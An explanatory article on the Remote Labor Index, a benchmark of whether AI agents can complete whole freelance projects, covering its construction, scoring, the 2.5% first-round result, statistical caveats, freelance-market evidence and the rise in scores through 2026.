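# The Remote Labor Index and the finding that AI agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects

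## How the Remote Labor Index was built and scored

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects, from the client's instructions to the finished files, at a quality that a paying client would accept. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025, the best agent they had tested, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task over many steps without human help. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions and keeps it working in a loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together. An RLI score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and the same model can score differently in another one.

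The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the large-scale risks of AI and argues for safety standards. More than 700 researchers and public figures have signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Scale AI, also in San Francisco, built its business on labeling data for companies that train AI models, and also tests models. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, but none of the six agents in the first round was a Meta product.

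AI models had been improving quickly on tests of knowledge and of narrow skills such as basic web browsing or coding, but the Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that these scores do not measure how AI can affect the economy. Freelance work suited a new test of this because each job comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product to compare against. Scale AI described the test as asking whether an AI can be the freelancer, which is harder than helping a freelancer with parts of a job.

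Before the RLI, Miserendino and colleagues had tested models on freelance programming jobs that clients had paid for, in a benchmark called SWE-Lancer. The RLI's main novelty is its breadth, as it covers animation, architecture, product design, music and games as well as code. *UpBench* (2025), a test built on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, lists both benchmarks as forerunners and describes the RLI as the multi-sector one.

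### From past commission to test project

In one project in the index, the client had a scanned cadastral plan of an apartment (the official drawing of the property), photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The brief asks for three bathroom designs with rendered views, six furniture layouts, lighting and electrical plans for the chosen layout, and a clean scale drawing of the floor plan. A professional produced all of it, and agents get the same brief and files.

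To find jobs like this, the researchers started with Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work. They excluded 18 as unsuitable and looked for freelancers in the rest. They bought 550 samples of past work from 358 freelancers, for $15 to $200 each. The price used in the index is what the freelancer originally earned for the work, not what the researchers paid for a copy of it. If the original figure was unavailable, the index uses the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for doing the work again.

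The researchers then checked that each brief and its input files held everything someone new to the project would need, and that the professional's work, the human deliverable, completed the job. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They put every brief under the same three headings (the work, the material provided, and the deliverables), keeping the client's wording where they could. They dropped jobs whose files their viewing software could not display. This left 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories. Ten are public, and the other 230 are private to keep them out of future models' training data.

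Some of the projects came from outside Upwork. For what they call the long tail of digital work, the researchers either bought pieces or got the creator's permission to link to them. Clients had paid for most, but not all, of the work in the index.

The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the average time to 28.9 hours. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. The professionals reported these numbers themselves, often rounded, and the researchers used the midpoint when they gave a range. Prices are available for 95% of the projects and times for 84%. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so they somewhat understate what the work would cost today.

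The published project prices total $143,991, which is a mean of about $600 across all 240 projects, but the stated mean is $632.60. Missing prices account for nearly all of the gap, since dividing the total by 228 projects (95% of 240) gives $631.54. The total therefore excludes the value of the remaining dozen or so projects.

The breakdown by source is also odd, because its groups of 207, 7 and 33 add up to 247 instead of 240. Since 207 and 33 make exactly 240, the 7 may be a subset that was counted twice, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

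The total of 240 projects appears correct because it fits the scores. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes scoring on only the 230 private projects. But it lists one rate as 2.08%, which is five projects out of 240, while five out of 230 would be 2.17%.

### What the index leaves out

The researchers wanted self-contained jobs that an evaluator could check at a desk, which explains most of the exclusions. They left out physical work and open-ended contractor roles with no final product. They also excluded work that inherently needs contact with the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work that needs a team, such as project management. Agents were told not to ask questions, so jobs that depend on a conversation would not have fit the format.

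The researchers also excluded jobs whose quality can only be judged over time, such as search engine optimization, because nobody can tell on the day of delivery whether a website will rise in the search results. They excluded testing a client's live website because it would have meant working on someone's running systems, and desktop software because evaluators could not view it in a browser. They dropped most legal work because it contained personal information, but kept corporate and contract law.

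The researchers left out content writing, business writing and marketing copy because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have told the researchers little. This is reasonable for a test meant to track progress on hard work, but it removes jobs that agents would have passed, and how much that skews the result is debatable. The researchers applied this rule only to whole categories and did not remove individual projects from the remaining ones for being within reach of current models.

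### Judging the work

Trained evaluators judged the agents' work in place of the original clients, who had accepted the professional's version, usually by paying for it. The evaluators were instructed to ask whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work.

An evaluator first read the brief and looked over the human deliverable, then opened the agent's files in a web-based viewer that can show CAD drawings, 3D models, layered design files and playable games. The evaluator gave one of three ratings and wrote a justification:

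1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the human deliverable, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the human deliverable.

Three evaluators judged the work independently and the majority decided the verdict, but if two agreed, a third wasn't needed. Work judged as good as the professional's counts as a success.

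Evaluators used the human deliverable as the standard, so if the professional had left out something minor, they were to forgive the same omission by the agent. They were to stop and fail the project if they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average. That is a short time to check work that took a professional a day or more, but some failures, such as a corrupt file or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, are quick to spot. The researchers expected judging to take longer, and evaluators to disagree more, as the agents' work improved.

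Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Because nearly every attempt failed, this agreement alone does not show that they passed the right projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

The follow-up checks are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had rated as good as the professional's. This was feasible because there were so few, and it makes it unlikely that any false successes remain. To look for successes wrongly marked as failures, two researchers picked 50 projects at random and judged one agent's work on each. They found no case where evaluators had wrongly preferred the human deliverable.

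Finding no wrongly failed projects in 50 is reassuring, but 50 is a small sample. If the true error rate were 5.8%, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20, which is why the researchers give 5.8% as their upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit is loose compared with a top score of 2.5%. It would mean about 14 wrongly failed projects in 240, more than twice the six that Manus passed. Nothing suggests the rate was close to that high. Still, the audit of successes could only lower the score, so any remaining error more likely understates the agents' performance.

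All this is slow and expensive. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a later update on the scores from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that Scale AI's research arm still does it by hand. In the update, CAIS also rejected an AI judge because its scores were too generous.

### The four measures

The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the majority verdict is a 2 or a 3. Each of the 240 projects accounts for about 0.4 percentage points, so small differences between the lowest-scoring agents amount to one or two projects.

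The automation rate counts only acceptable work, so an agent that improves from hopeless to almost acceptable on every project still scores zero, which test designers call a floor effect. The researchers therefore added an Elo score, a relative rating also used in chess. Evaluators compared two agents' work on the same project, alongside the human deliverable, and judged which came closer to completing the job and which was better overall. The researchers used the completion judgment if at least one agent had failed and the overall quality judgment if both had succeeded. Each pair of agents was compared on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25.

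A statistical model then turned these results, together with the comparisons against the human deliverables, into one number per agent. The human baseline sits at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In general, the chance that an agent with rating R beats the human is

1 / (1 + 10^((1,000 − R) / 400)).

An agent rated 600 would win one comparison for every ten it lost, and an agent rated 200 would win one for every hundred. These judgments were harder to make than the pass-or-fail ones. Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of them, compared with about 33% expected by chance, but they favored opposite agents only 5.9% of the time.

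Dollars earned is the sum of the original human prices of the projects an agent completed, out of a possible $143,991. This metric gives more weight to expensive projects, but it is somewhat less stable because the single $22,500 project makes up about 16% of the total. One verdict on that project would outweigh dozens of verdicts on logos and sound effects.

Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the cheapest acceptable method, human or AI, does each one. It works like a price index for a fixed basket of goods. Suppose the basket held just three projects and two agents had tried them all:

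| Invented project | Human price | Cost with agent A | Cost with agent B | Cheapest acceptable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $2 | $5 | $2 |
| Dashboard | $300 | fails | $30 | $30 |
| Floor plan | $1,600 | fails | fails | $1,600 |
| Whole set | $2,000 | | | $1,632 |

The cost of the set falls from $2,000 to $1,632, so autoflation is 18.4%. Agent B has an automation rate of 67% here and has earned $400 of a possible $2,000, but most of the cost remains because the expensive job still needs a person. Autoflation also pools the best results of all agents, so one wrongly accepted deliverable from any of them would permanently raise the figure, which is another reason for the audit of successes. The definition does not account for failed attempts or the time a buyer would spend finding out which deliverables were usable, so a real buyer would save less.

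Scale AI lists "cost savings" instead of autoflation on its leaderboard page. It calculates this measure separately for each agent by averaging the percentage saved on each project, counting failures as zero. Agent B saves 95% on the logo, 90% on the dashboard and nothing on the floor plan, an average of about 62%. That is much higher than the 18% Agent B alone would cut from the total bill, because the average gives the $100 logo as much weight as the $1,600 floor plan.

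## The October 2025 result

All six AI agents in the first round failed on more than 97% of the projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported the scores below in *Remote Labor Index*. Each project count is the automation rate multiplied by 240.

| Agent | Maker | Automation rate | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
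| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

The agents succeeded in 25 of 1,440 attempts. Some agents may have completed the same projects, so together they completed between 6 and 25 different projects.

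### Uncertainty in the ranking

The agents completed so few projects that a different selection of 240 could easily have changed their order. Scale AI's leaderboard has no confidence interval for the automation rate, but one can be calculated from the counts. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here, the true value is the share of projects an agent would complete from an endless supply of similar ones.

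The textbook formula puts the same margin on both sides of the observed rate, which works badly when successes are rare. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's two successes, it gives an impossible lower limit of about −0.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small AI tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method designed for pass-or-fail data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for such data.

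If p is the observed rate, n is the number of projects and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the Wilson limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For Manus, p is 0.025 and n is 240, which gives (0.0330 ± 0.0213) / 1.016, or about 1.2% to 5.3%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives about 0.2% to 3.0%, so the ranges for the highest- and lowest-scoring agents overlap.

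The agents all tried the same projects, so comparing them directly is more sensitive than checking whether their ranges overlap. Only projects that one agent completed and the other failed can show a difference between them. In the case most favorable to Manus, it completed both of the projects that Gemini completed, plus four that Gemini failed. If the two agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that completed any of those four, and the same agent would complete all four about one time in eight. Statisticians usually want a probability of one in twenty or less before they rule out chance, so even the gap between first and last place is weak evidence of a real difference.

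The main finding is much more certain. Even at the top of its interval, Manus would fail on almost 95% of similar projects. But the interval accounts only for chance in which projects were selected, not for any mistakes by the evaluators or handicaps in the test conditions.

### Money and Elo scores

The six projects Manus completed had a combined human price of $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 total. (Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* gave $1,810, but the paper, Scale AI and Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) all gave $1,720.) That share is less than half of Manus's automation rate because the six projects had an average price of about $287, compared with $632.60 for the whole index.

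The projects the agents completed weren't especially cheap compared with a typical project, since the median price is $200. A few very expensive projects pull up the average price, and the agents completed none of those. No agent earned more than $1,720 in total, so none can have completed a project priced above that.

On the Elo scale, Manus scored 509 against the human baseline of 1,000. Because nearly every attempt failed, most of the information about which agents were better came from comparing failed deliverables, and the automation rate ignores differences between those. The 98-point gap between Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro means that evaluators would prefer Manus's work in about 64% of comparisons between the two.

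Elo scores are less useful for comparing agents with people. A score of 509 implies that Manus would beat the human professional about 5.6% of the time, but evaluators found its work at least as good on only 2.5% of projects. The statistical model gives each agent a single score, so it can't reproduce every comparison exactly. The automation rate better indicates how often a client would accept the work.

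Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the Elo scores that agents were improving steadily, with newer models generally ahead of older ones, but the first six scores support this only weakly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. Manus scored highest of all with work that mostly dated from June. The agents also used different scaffolds, so it is hard to attribute any difference in scores to the models alone.

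### Test conditions

Manus and ChatGPT agent are finished products with their own tools, so the researchers gave them little beyond the job and a list of file types the evaluators could open. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in OpenHands, a scaffold that let them write files and run commands. The researchers added tools for generating images, speech and video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a remote Linux desktop, where it could also take screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. On the advice of early users, the researchers told it to inspect screenshots of its output and check its code for errors.

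GPT-5 attempted the projects both from the command line, where it completed four, and on a graphical desktop, where it completed two. The researchers used the better result in their main table and took the difference as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a graphical desktop. They may be right, but a gap of two projects and about five Elo points is weak evidence. The paper also lists the same earnings, $858, for GPT-5's two completed desktop projects as for Grok 4's five, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

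Each deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to generate, less than a tenth of the $30 limit per project, and no agent exceeded that limit. Time may have been a tighter constraint. Sessions on the graphical desktop ended after an hour by default, which is short for a job that involves rendering video or 3D scenes.

The researchers generated most of Manus's work in June 2025 and the rest in September, so the top score mainly reflects the product as it was four months before the paper came out. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, a review of three tests of this kind, concludes that the first round's setup probably got less out of the agents than they were capable of. The 2.5% is therefore best read as what agents achieved with simple setups and a couple of dollars per project.

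### Why the work failed

To find out what went wrong, the researchers grouped the written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several problems, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic geometric shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Product videos delivered without the 3D model the client had asked for |
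| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in a format the client couldn't use |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looked different in each 3D view |

These percentages probably understate how often problems occurred together. Evaluators were supposed to stop once they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and they couldn't judge the quality of a drawing if the file wouldn't open.

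One project required five short clips of a new pair of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The clips had to show features such as the silicone tips and a replaceable battery in the stem. No agent produced acceptable work, according to The Washington Post (2026). GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made poor 3D models. Manus made no models, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip.

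A jewelry project failed in a different way. The client supplied an image of an existing ring and wanted its diamond changed to another cut. According to Scale AI, the agent ignored the image and submitted pictures of two new rings, which looked amateurish and didn't match each other. More polished pictures of new rings still wouldn't have met the client's request.

Other failures were harder to spot. The best agent's digital version of a hand-drawn floor plan looked plausible, but the Post found it was completely wrong. AI-made dashboards of world happiness data looked adequate at first, but countries were missing data, text overlapped and legends had the wrong colors. A client could easily accept work like this and discover the problems later.

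The Post also described a web game that was playable but ignored the client's request for a brewing theme. It reported that the human version cost $1,485, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one for less than $30. Sonnet earned only $1,280 on the entire index, so evaluators can't have accepted its game, and the lower cost was not a real saving.

### What the agents completed

Most of the successes were audio and image projects. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated the vocals from the accompaniment in a song, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also made logos and advertisements. Manus, for example, completed two Halloween-themed Facebook ads that had to include the client's recipe photos, a discount and a coupon code.

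The remaining successes were mainly writing and data work, such as reports, web scraping and interactive charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a web visualization that required only code. The researchers noted that agents could handle simple projects like this well, but that such projects are a small part of remote work.

Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch and bad at editing or following a precise brief with many steps. The ring fits this conclusion, but several of the successes don't. Separating vocals and joining audio clips are both editing jobs, and the Halloween ads had to combine supplied photos with exact wording. The successes seem to be projects where one tool or one short program could do most of the work, so the agent didn't have to keep many parts consistent. Both explanations are tentative because they rest on at most 25 different projects.

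### The researchers' diagnosis

Mazeika and colleagues found that many projects failed because the agents could not check their work and fix mistakes. They saw this most in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result, listening to it or trying it out. An architect can turn a 3D model around and notice that a door opens into a wall. An agent that built the model by writing code has to produce an image of it, notice the mistake, and work out which code to change.

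The researchers drew on *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which rated models on ten mental abilities worth 10 points each, for the claim that models were weak at this. The two papers share several authors, including Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for visual processing. It got none for visual reasoning, which includes recognizing a shape after it has been rotated. It got 6 points for auditory processing, all for recognizing speech and for its own voice, and none for rhythm or musical judgment.

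These ratings match the broad pattern of results, but Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their scores do not directly predict automation. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another explanation in the Post. Human designers make 3D models with visual software, while AI systems usually try to write code instead, because their training has made them best at text and programming. An agent may therefore do poorly on a design project partly because it has trouble operating the right software, even if it can see what is wrong.

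Jason Hausenloy, one of the RLI researchers, also blamed a lack of long-term memory, since models can't learn from mistakes or remember feedback over days and weeks. This would matter a lot in an ordinary job, but it is a less convincing explanation for failures on the RLI, where each project was self-contained and the agents received no client feedback.

Weak visual and audio perception can't explain every failure either. Empty folders and missing files were common, and an agent can notice both without seeing well. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to inspect its own output didn't put it ahead of the other agents, though the researchers didn't report a run without those instructions for comparison. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely looked at it critically, and that results improved when a second agent reviewed each deliverable.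 This suggests that agents could have caught some of the mistakes behind these failures by checking their work properly.

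## What was concluded from the result, and the objections

Scale AI opened its announcement with the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?", and many writers soon took the 2.5% score as the answer.

BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, wrote that the findings might calm fears of immediate, large-scale displacement of digital freelancers. Allwork.Space (2026), a news site about work, argued that talk of broad worker replacement was premature. It reasoned that companies also rely on their staff for accountability, judgment, trust and memory of how things are done, so an agent that fails at self-contained projects must be even further from replacing an employee.

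The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* used the result as evidence against the claim that AI would replace all remote workers within five years. That claim is close to a forecast of human-level AI, since remote jobs together require most human mental skills.

Others found the result less reassuring. Freelance Informer warned freelancers that AI agents were steadily improving despite the low score. HR Leader, a trade publication, didn't expect agents to replace remote workers soon, but it did expect parts of marketing, writing, programming and analysis to need fewer people.

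Mazeika and colleagues presented the score as a baseline for tracking the technology. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, also describe the RLI as a baseline that updates as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues further argued that AI could differ from earlier labor-saving machines. People who lost work to those machines could move into new kinds of work that the machines couldn't do, but a sufficiently general AI could automate new jobs as they arise.

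The result is strong evidence that, in late 2025, a client could not hand a typical project of this kind to an agent and expect usable work. The conclusions about employment and about the next five years depend on further assumptions.

### Projects, tasks and jobs

The automation rate counts whole projects. A job usually involves many projects, and each project involves many tasks, so completing 2.5% of projects does not mean completing 2.5% of jobs or tasks. An agent that draws a good floor plan but produces bad 3D views fails the project, even though an architect could still use the floor plan.

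A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project has several parts, an agent has the same chance of getting each part right, and one bad part ruins the whole:

| Chance of getting each part right | Two-part projects completed | Ten-part projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 2.8% |
| 83% | 69% | 16% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |

In the top row, the agent does 70% of the work correctly but completes only 2.8% of the ten-part projects. Real projects don't divide this neatly, and an agent that fails at one part is probably more likely to fail at the next. Many RLI deliverables were also poor throughout, so the 70% is not an estimate of how much the tested agents got right.

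All-or-nothing scoring helps explain why a test from a month earlier gave such a different result. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave models work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with an expert's, without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good or better in just under half of the comparisons. GPT-5 reached roughly 40% on this measure but completed 1.7% of the RLI projects.

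Both results can be right because the tests covered different work. GDPval tasks took an expert about seven hours on average, compared with 28.9 hours for RLI projects, and their instructions were more precise. Most GDPval tasks required documents, slides or spreadsheets, which a model can produce with text and code. Many RLI projects required animation, 3D models or drawings that had to be consistent with one another. GDPval therefore shows that models could do many well-defined pieces of professional work, while the RLI shows that agents could rarely deliver a large and varied project on their own.

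Neither test measures how much AI helps a person who stays in charge. The most widely cited attempt to estimate this is *GPTs are GPTs*, published in 2023 by Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, as Lund and colleagues explain.

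An estimate of 80% and a score of 2.5% can describe the same technology because halving the time for one task is much easier than finishing a whole project. But the exposure figures have weaknesses. They come from judgments about written task descriptions rather than from finished work, and they date from the time of GPT-4. Lund and colleagues also cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models rate the same tasks and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

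A low automation rate doesn't rule out job losses, because AI can reduce the need for workers by helping with part of a job. If it cut 30% from the time every project takes, the same amount of work would need 30% fewer hours, even if agents completed no project alone. But even a high automation rate wouldn't guarantee job losses. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment in an industry to grow. People may also keep a role because customers want human contact or an institution needs someone to be accountable.

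### The choice of projects

The RLI leans toward design, video and computer-aided design (CAD), where agents were weak, and leaves out most writing, where they were strong. A different mix of projects could have given a much higher score. As a hypothetical example, if writing had made up a fifth of the projects and agents had completed half of those, a score of 2.5% on the rest would have meant 12% overall.

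Allwork.Space argued the opposite, that the test makes remote work look easier to automate than it is, because the RLI also leaves out work that depends on clients or a team. This is plausible for project management, which requires keeping track of people and changing plans for months. It is less obvious for tutoring or customer service, since language models are built for conversation. The researchers didn't test agents on any of this work, so the RLI provides no evidence either way.

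The freelancers who sold their past work to the researchers may also have offered pieces they were proud of, in which case the agents were compared with better work than a client usually receives.

The 2.5% therefore applies to the 240 projects and others like them. Estimating a rate for remote work in general would require some way to weight the missing categories, and the RLI alone doesn't show whether a representative sample would have given a higher or lower score.

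### One attempt, without questions

A freelancer can ask what a client means, show a draft and make changes. The price often covers a set number of revisions, and Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) advises freelancers to state that number in their quotes. The agents had to submit their work without asking questions or getting feedback.

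The agents were probably at a disadvantage because evaluators compared their first attempts with professionals' final versions, which clients had accepted and which may have gone through several drafts. Freelance Informer gives the example of a game whose enemies should feel "challenging but fair". A developer can achieve this only by having people play the game and then adjusting it.

The lack of contact with clients explains only some of the failures. The briefs were self-contained, and an agent should know without asking that a video file has to open. Feedback might have led the agents to fix such mistakes, but the client would have had to find them first. If a client has to check five versions of a dashboard, the agent has saved less labor than its low price suggests.

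The format is therefore suited to testing whether an agent can work entirely alone. It provides much less evidence about the more common arrangement, in which a person tells a chatbot what to change until the result is good enough.

### A low score and the speed of progress

A more basic objection to the argument that the result refuted short timelines is that a five-year forecast depends on how fast AI improves, and one round of tests measures only its ability at the time. The result did contradict the belief that agents could already do most remote work in 2025. To contradict a five-year forecast, a critic would also have needed evidence that progress would be slow.

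When scoring is all-or-nothing, a low score is an especially poor guide to future scores. In the table above, the agent completes 2.8% of ten-part projects when it gets 70% of the parts right and 16% when it gets 83% right, so a moderate improvement in reliability raises the score more than fivefold.

The actual score rose by a similar amount, with the best agent reaching 16% within eight months of the first result, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This supported Freelance Informer's warning more than the reassurance, although the first round had provided only weak evidence of a trend. The rise also shows that the 2.5% score was a poor reason to dismiss a forecast of human-level AI, though it doesn't prove any particular forecast right.

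### The score and the freelance market

Demand for some freelance work had fallen well before the RLI appeared, which suggests that clients may hire fewer freelancers even when an agent can't complete a whole project. The 2.5% score may therefore understate the effect of agents on the market.

An international research team analyzed more than 3 million postings on a freelance platform, from about a year before to a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. According to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, postings for writing "About Us" pages fell by 50%, and postings for translation fell by 30% for Western languages and about 20% for others. The team described this as a shift in demand rather than a wave of job losses. The chatbots of that period were much weaker than the agents in the RLI, so AI did not need a high automation rate to affect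 these kinds of work.

Upwork's managers said on their earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance platforms. At least half of the RLI projects fall in that price range, since their median price is $200.

The article also cites the data company Vollna, which examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Postings for writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27%, and translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

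Clients may have bought fewer small jobs because they could do the work themselves with a chatbot, correcting its output and accepting a less polished result than a professional's. The RLI doesn't measure how well AI does when a person corrects it, or whether clients would settle for less polished work. But the raw declines don't show how much AI was responsible. Almost every category shrank, and translation, which language models do well, shrank less than IT and networking, so something other than AI may have reduced demand across the platform.

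Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tried to separate the effect of AI from such general changes. They collected all 201,857 searchable worker profiles on Upwork in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 workers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a specific line of work. Their data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

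They gave each line of work an exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues' study, which is the share of its tasks that a language model alone could cut the time for by at least half. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then compared how the number of contracts per worker changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed fields. A slump across the whole platform would affect both, so the difference is a better measure of AI's effect.

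Contracts in the most exposed fields fell by about 7.0% relative to an unexposed field. The gap was 9.6% over the last four quarters of the data, so the effect was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

The true effect could be larger. Siddiq and Zhang could not observe workers who had closed their accounts before March 2026, and people who lost most of their work were probably more likely to leave. Their comparison group may also have lost work to AI, which would make the comparison understate the effect. They give audio and music production as an example of an unexposed field, but audio was one of the areas where the RLI agents had most of their successes. The exposure scores measure exposure to language models, so they can miss tools that generate or edit sound.

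The percentages are also approximate. Workers had no contracts in 52.2% of the quarters, so Siddiq and Zhang used the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. This treats a rise from zero contracts to one the same as a rise from one to three.

They also examined how clients chose among workers, using a model that predicted each worker's contracts from the worker's profile and hourly rate. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined importance of workers' self-descriptions, credentials and reputations fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed fields, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. The fall in contracts alone would explain some of the 7.8% drop, but not the rise for price. Demand also moved toward cheaper workers.

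Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, which makes hiring an expensive expert harder to justify. If they are right, AI can weaken a skilled freelancer's position even while people still do every project. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes the same pressure, based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Most of them used AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market. Clients who use the same tools know how quickly the work can be done and base the price on the faster time.

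AI has also created freelance work. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined jobs on Freelancer.com that mentioned ChatGPT and found that about 49% involved building it into software. Another 27% involved reproducing content that people would otherwise write.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Makhana Mornings reports the figures, which run through April 2026 and compare postings in the same line of work and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days of AI-related hourly contracts. The figures suggest that AI-related projects are bigger rather than better paid by the hour, although the figures come from different sets of contracts.

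These are associations, so they don't show that adding AI to a project makes it larger. They also concern jobs in which clients ask for AI, while the RLI concerns jobs that AI might do alone. A client who replaces a copywriter with ChatGPT posts no job, so they wouldn't appear in the comparison. AI-related work can therefore grow alongside the losses in writing and translation.

Economists disagree about how much AI has changed overall employment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI's overall effect is probably small, though it may be partly why new graduates are struggling to find work. Lund and colleagues, however, cite a study by Dominski and Lee, who compared US employment in late 2022 and early 2023 with employment two years later. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure to AI was associated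 with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points.

That period ended months before the first RLI result, so if AI caused any of the fall, it did so when agents could complete very few freelance projects alone. Lund and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure scores and found that no single one predicted the risk of unemployment well.

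## How the score rose in 2026

The best score on the RLI rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. Most of the increase came after the middle of 2026. The table shows the main steps, with project counts again calculated from the rates.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
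| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The score hardly moved for the first few months. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Manus 1.5 and GPT-5.2 each completed six projects, the same number as the original Manus, and Manus 1.6 Max completed seven. Opus 4.6 completed ten in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but chance could explain a gap of four projects over the original record.

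The July results showed a clearer increase. The 95% Wilson interval for Fable 5 is about 12% to 21%, well above the 1.2% to 5.3% for Manus. The Center for AI Safety published the results, and Scale AI's research arm ran the human judging.

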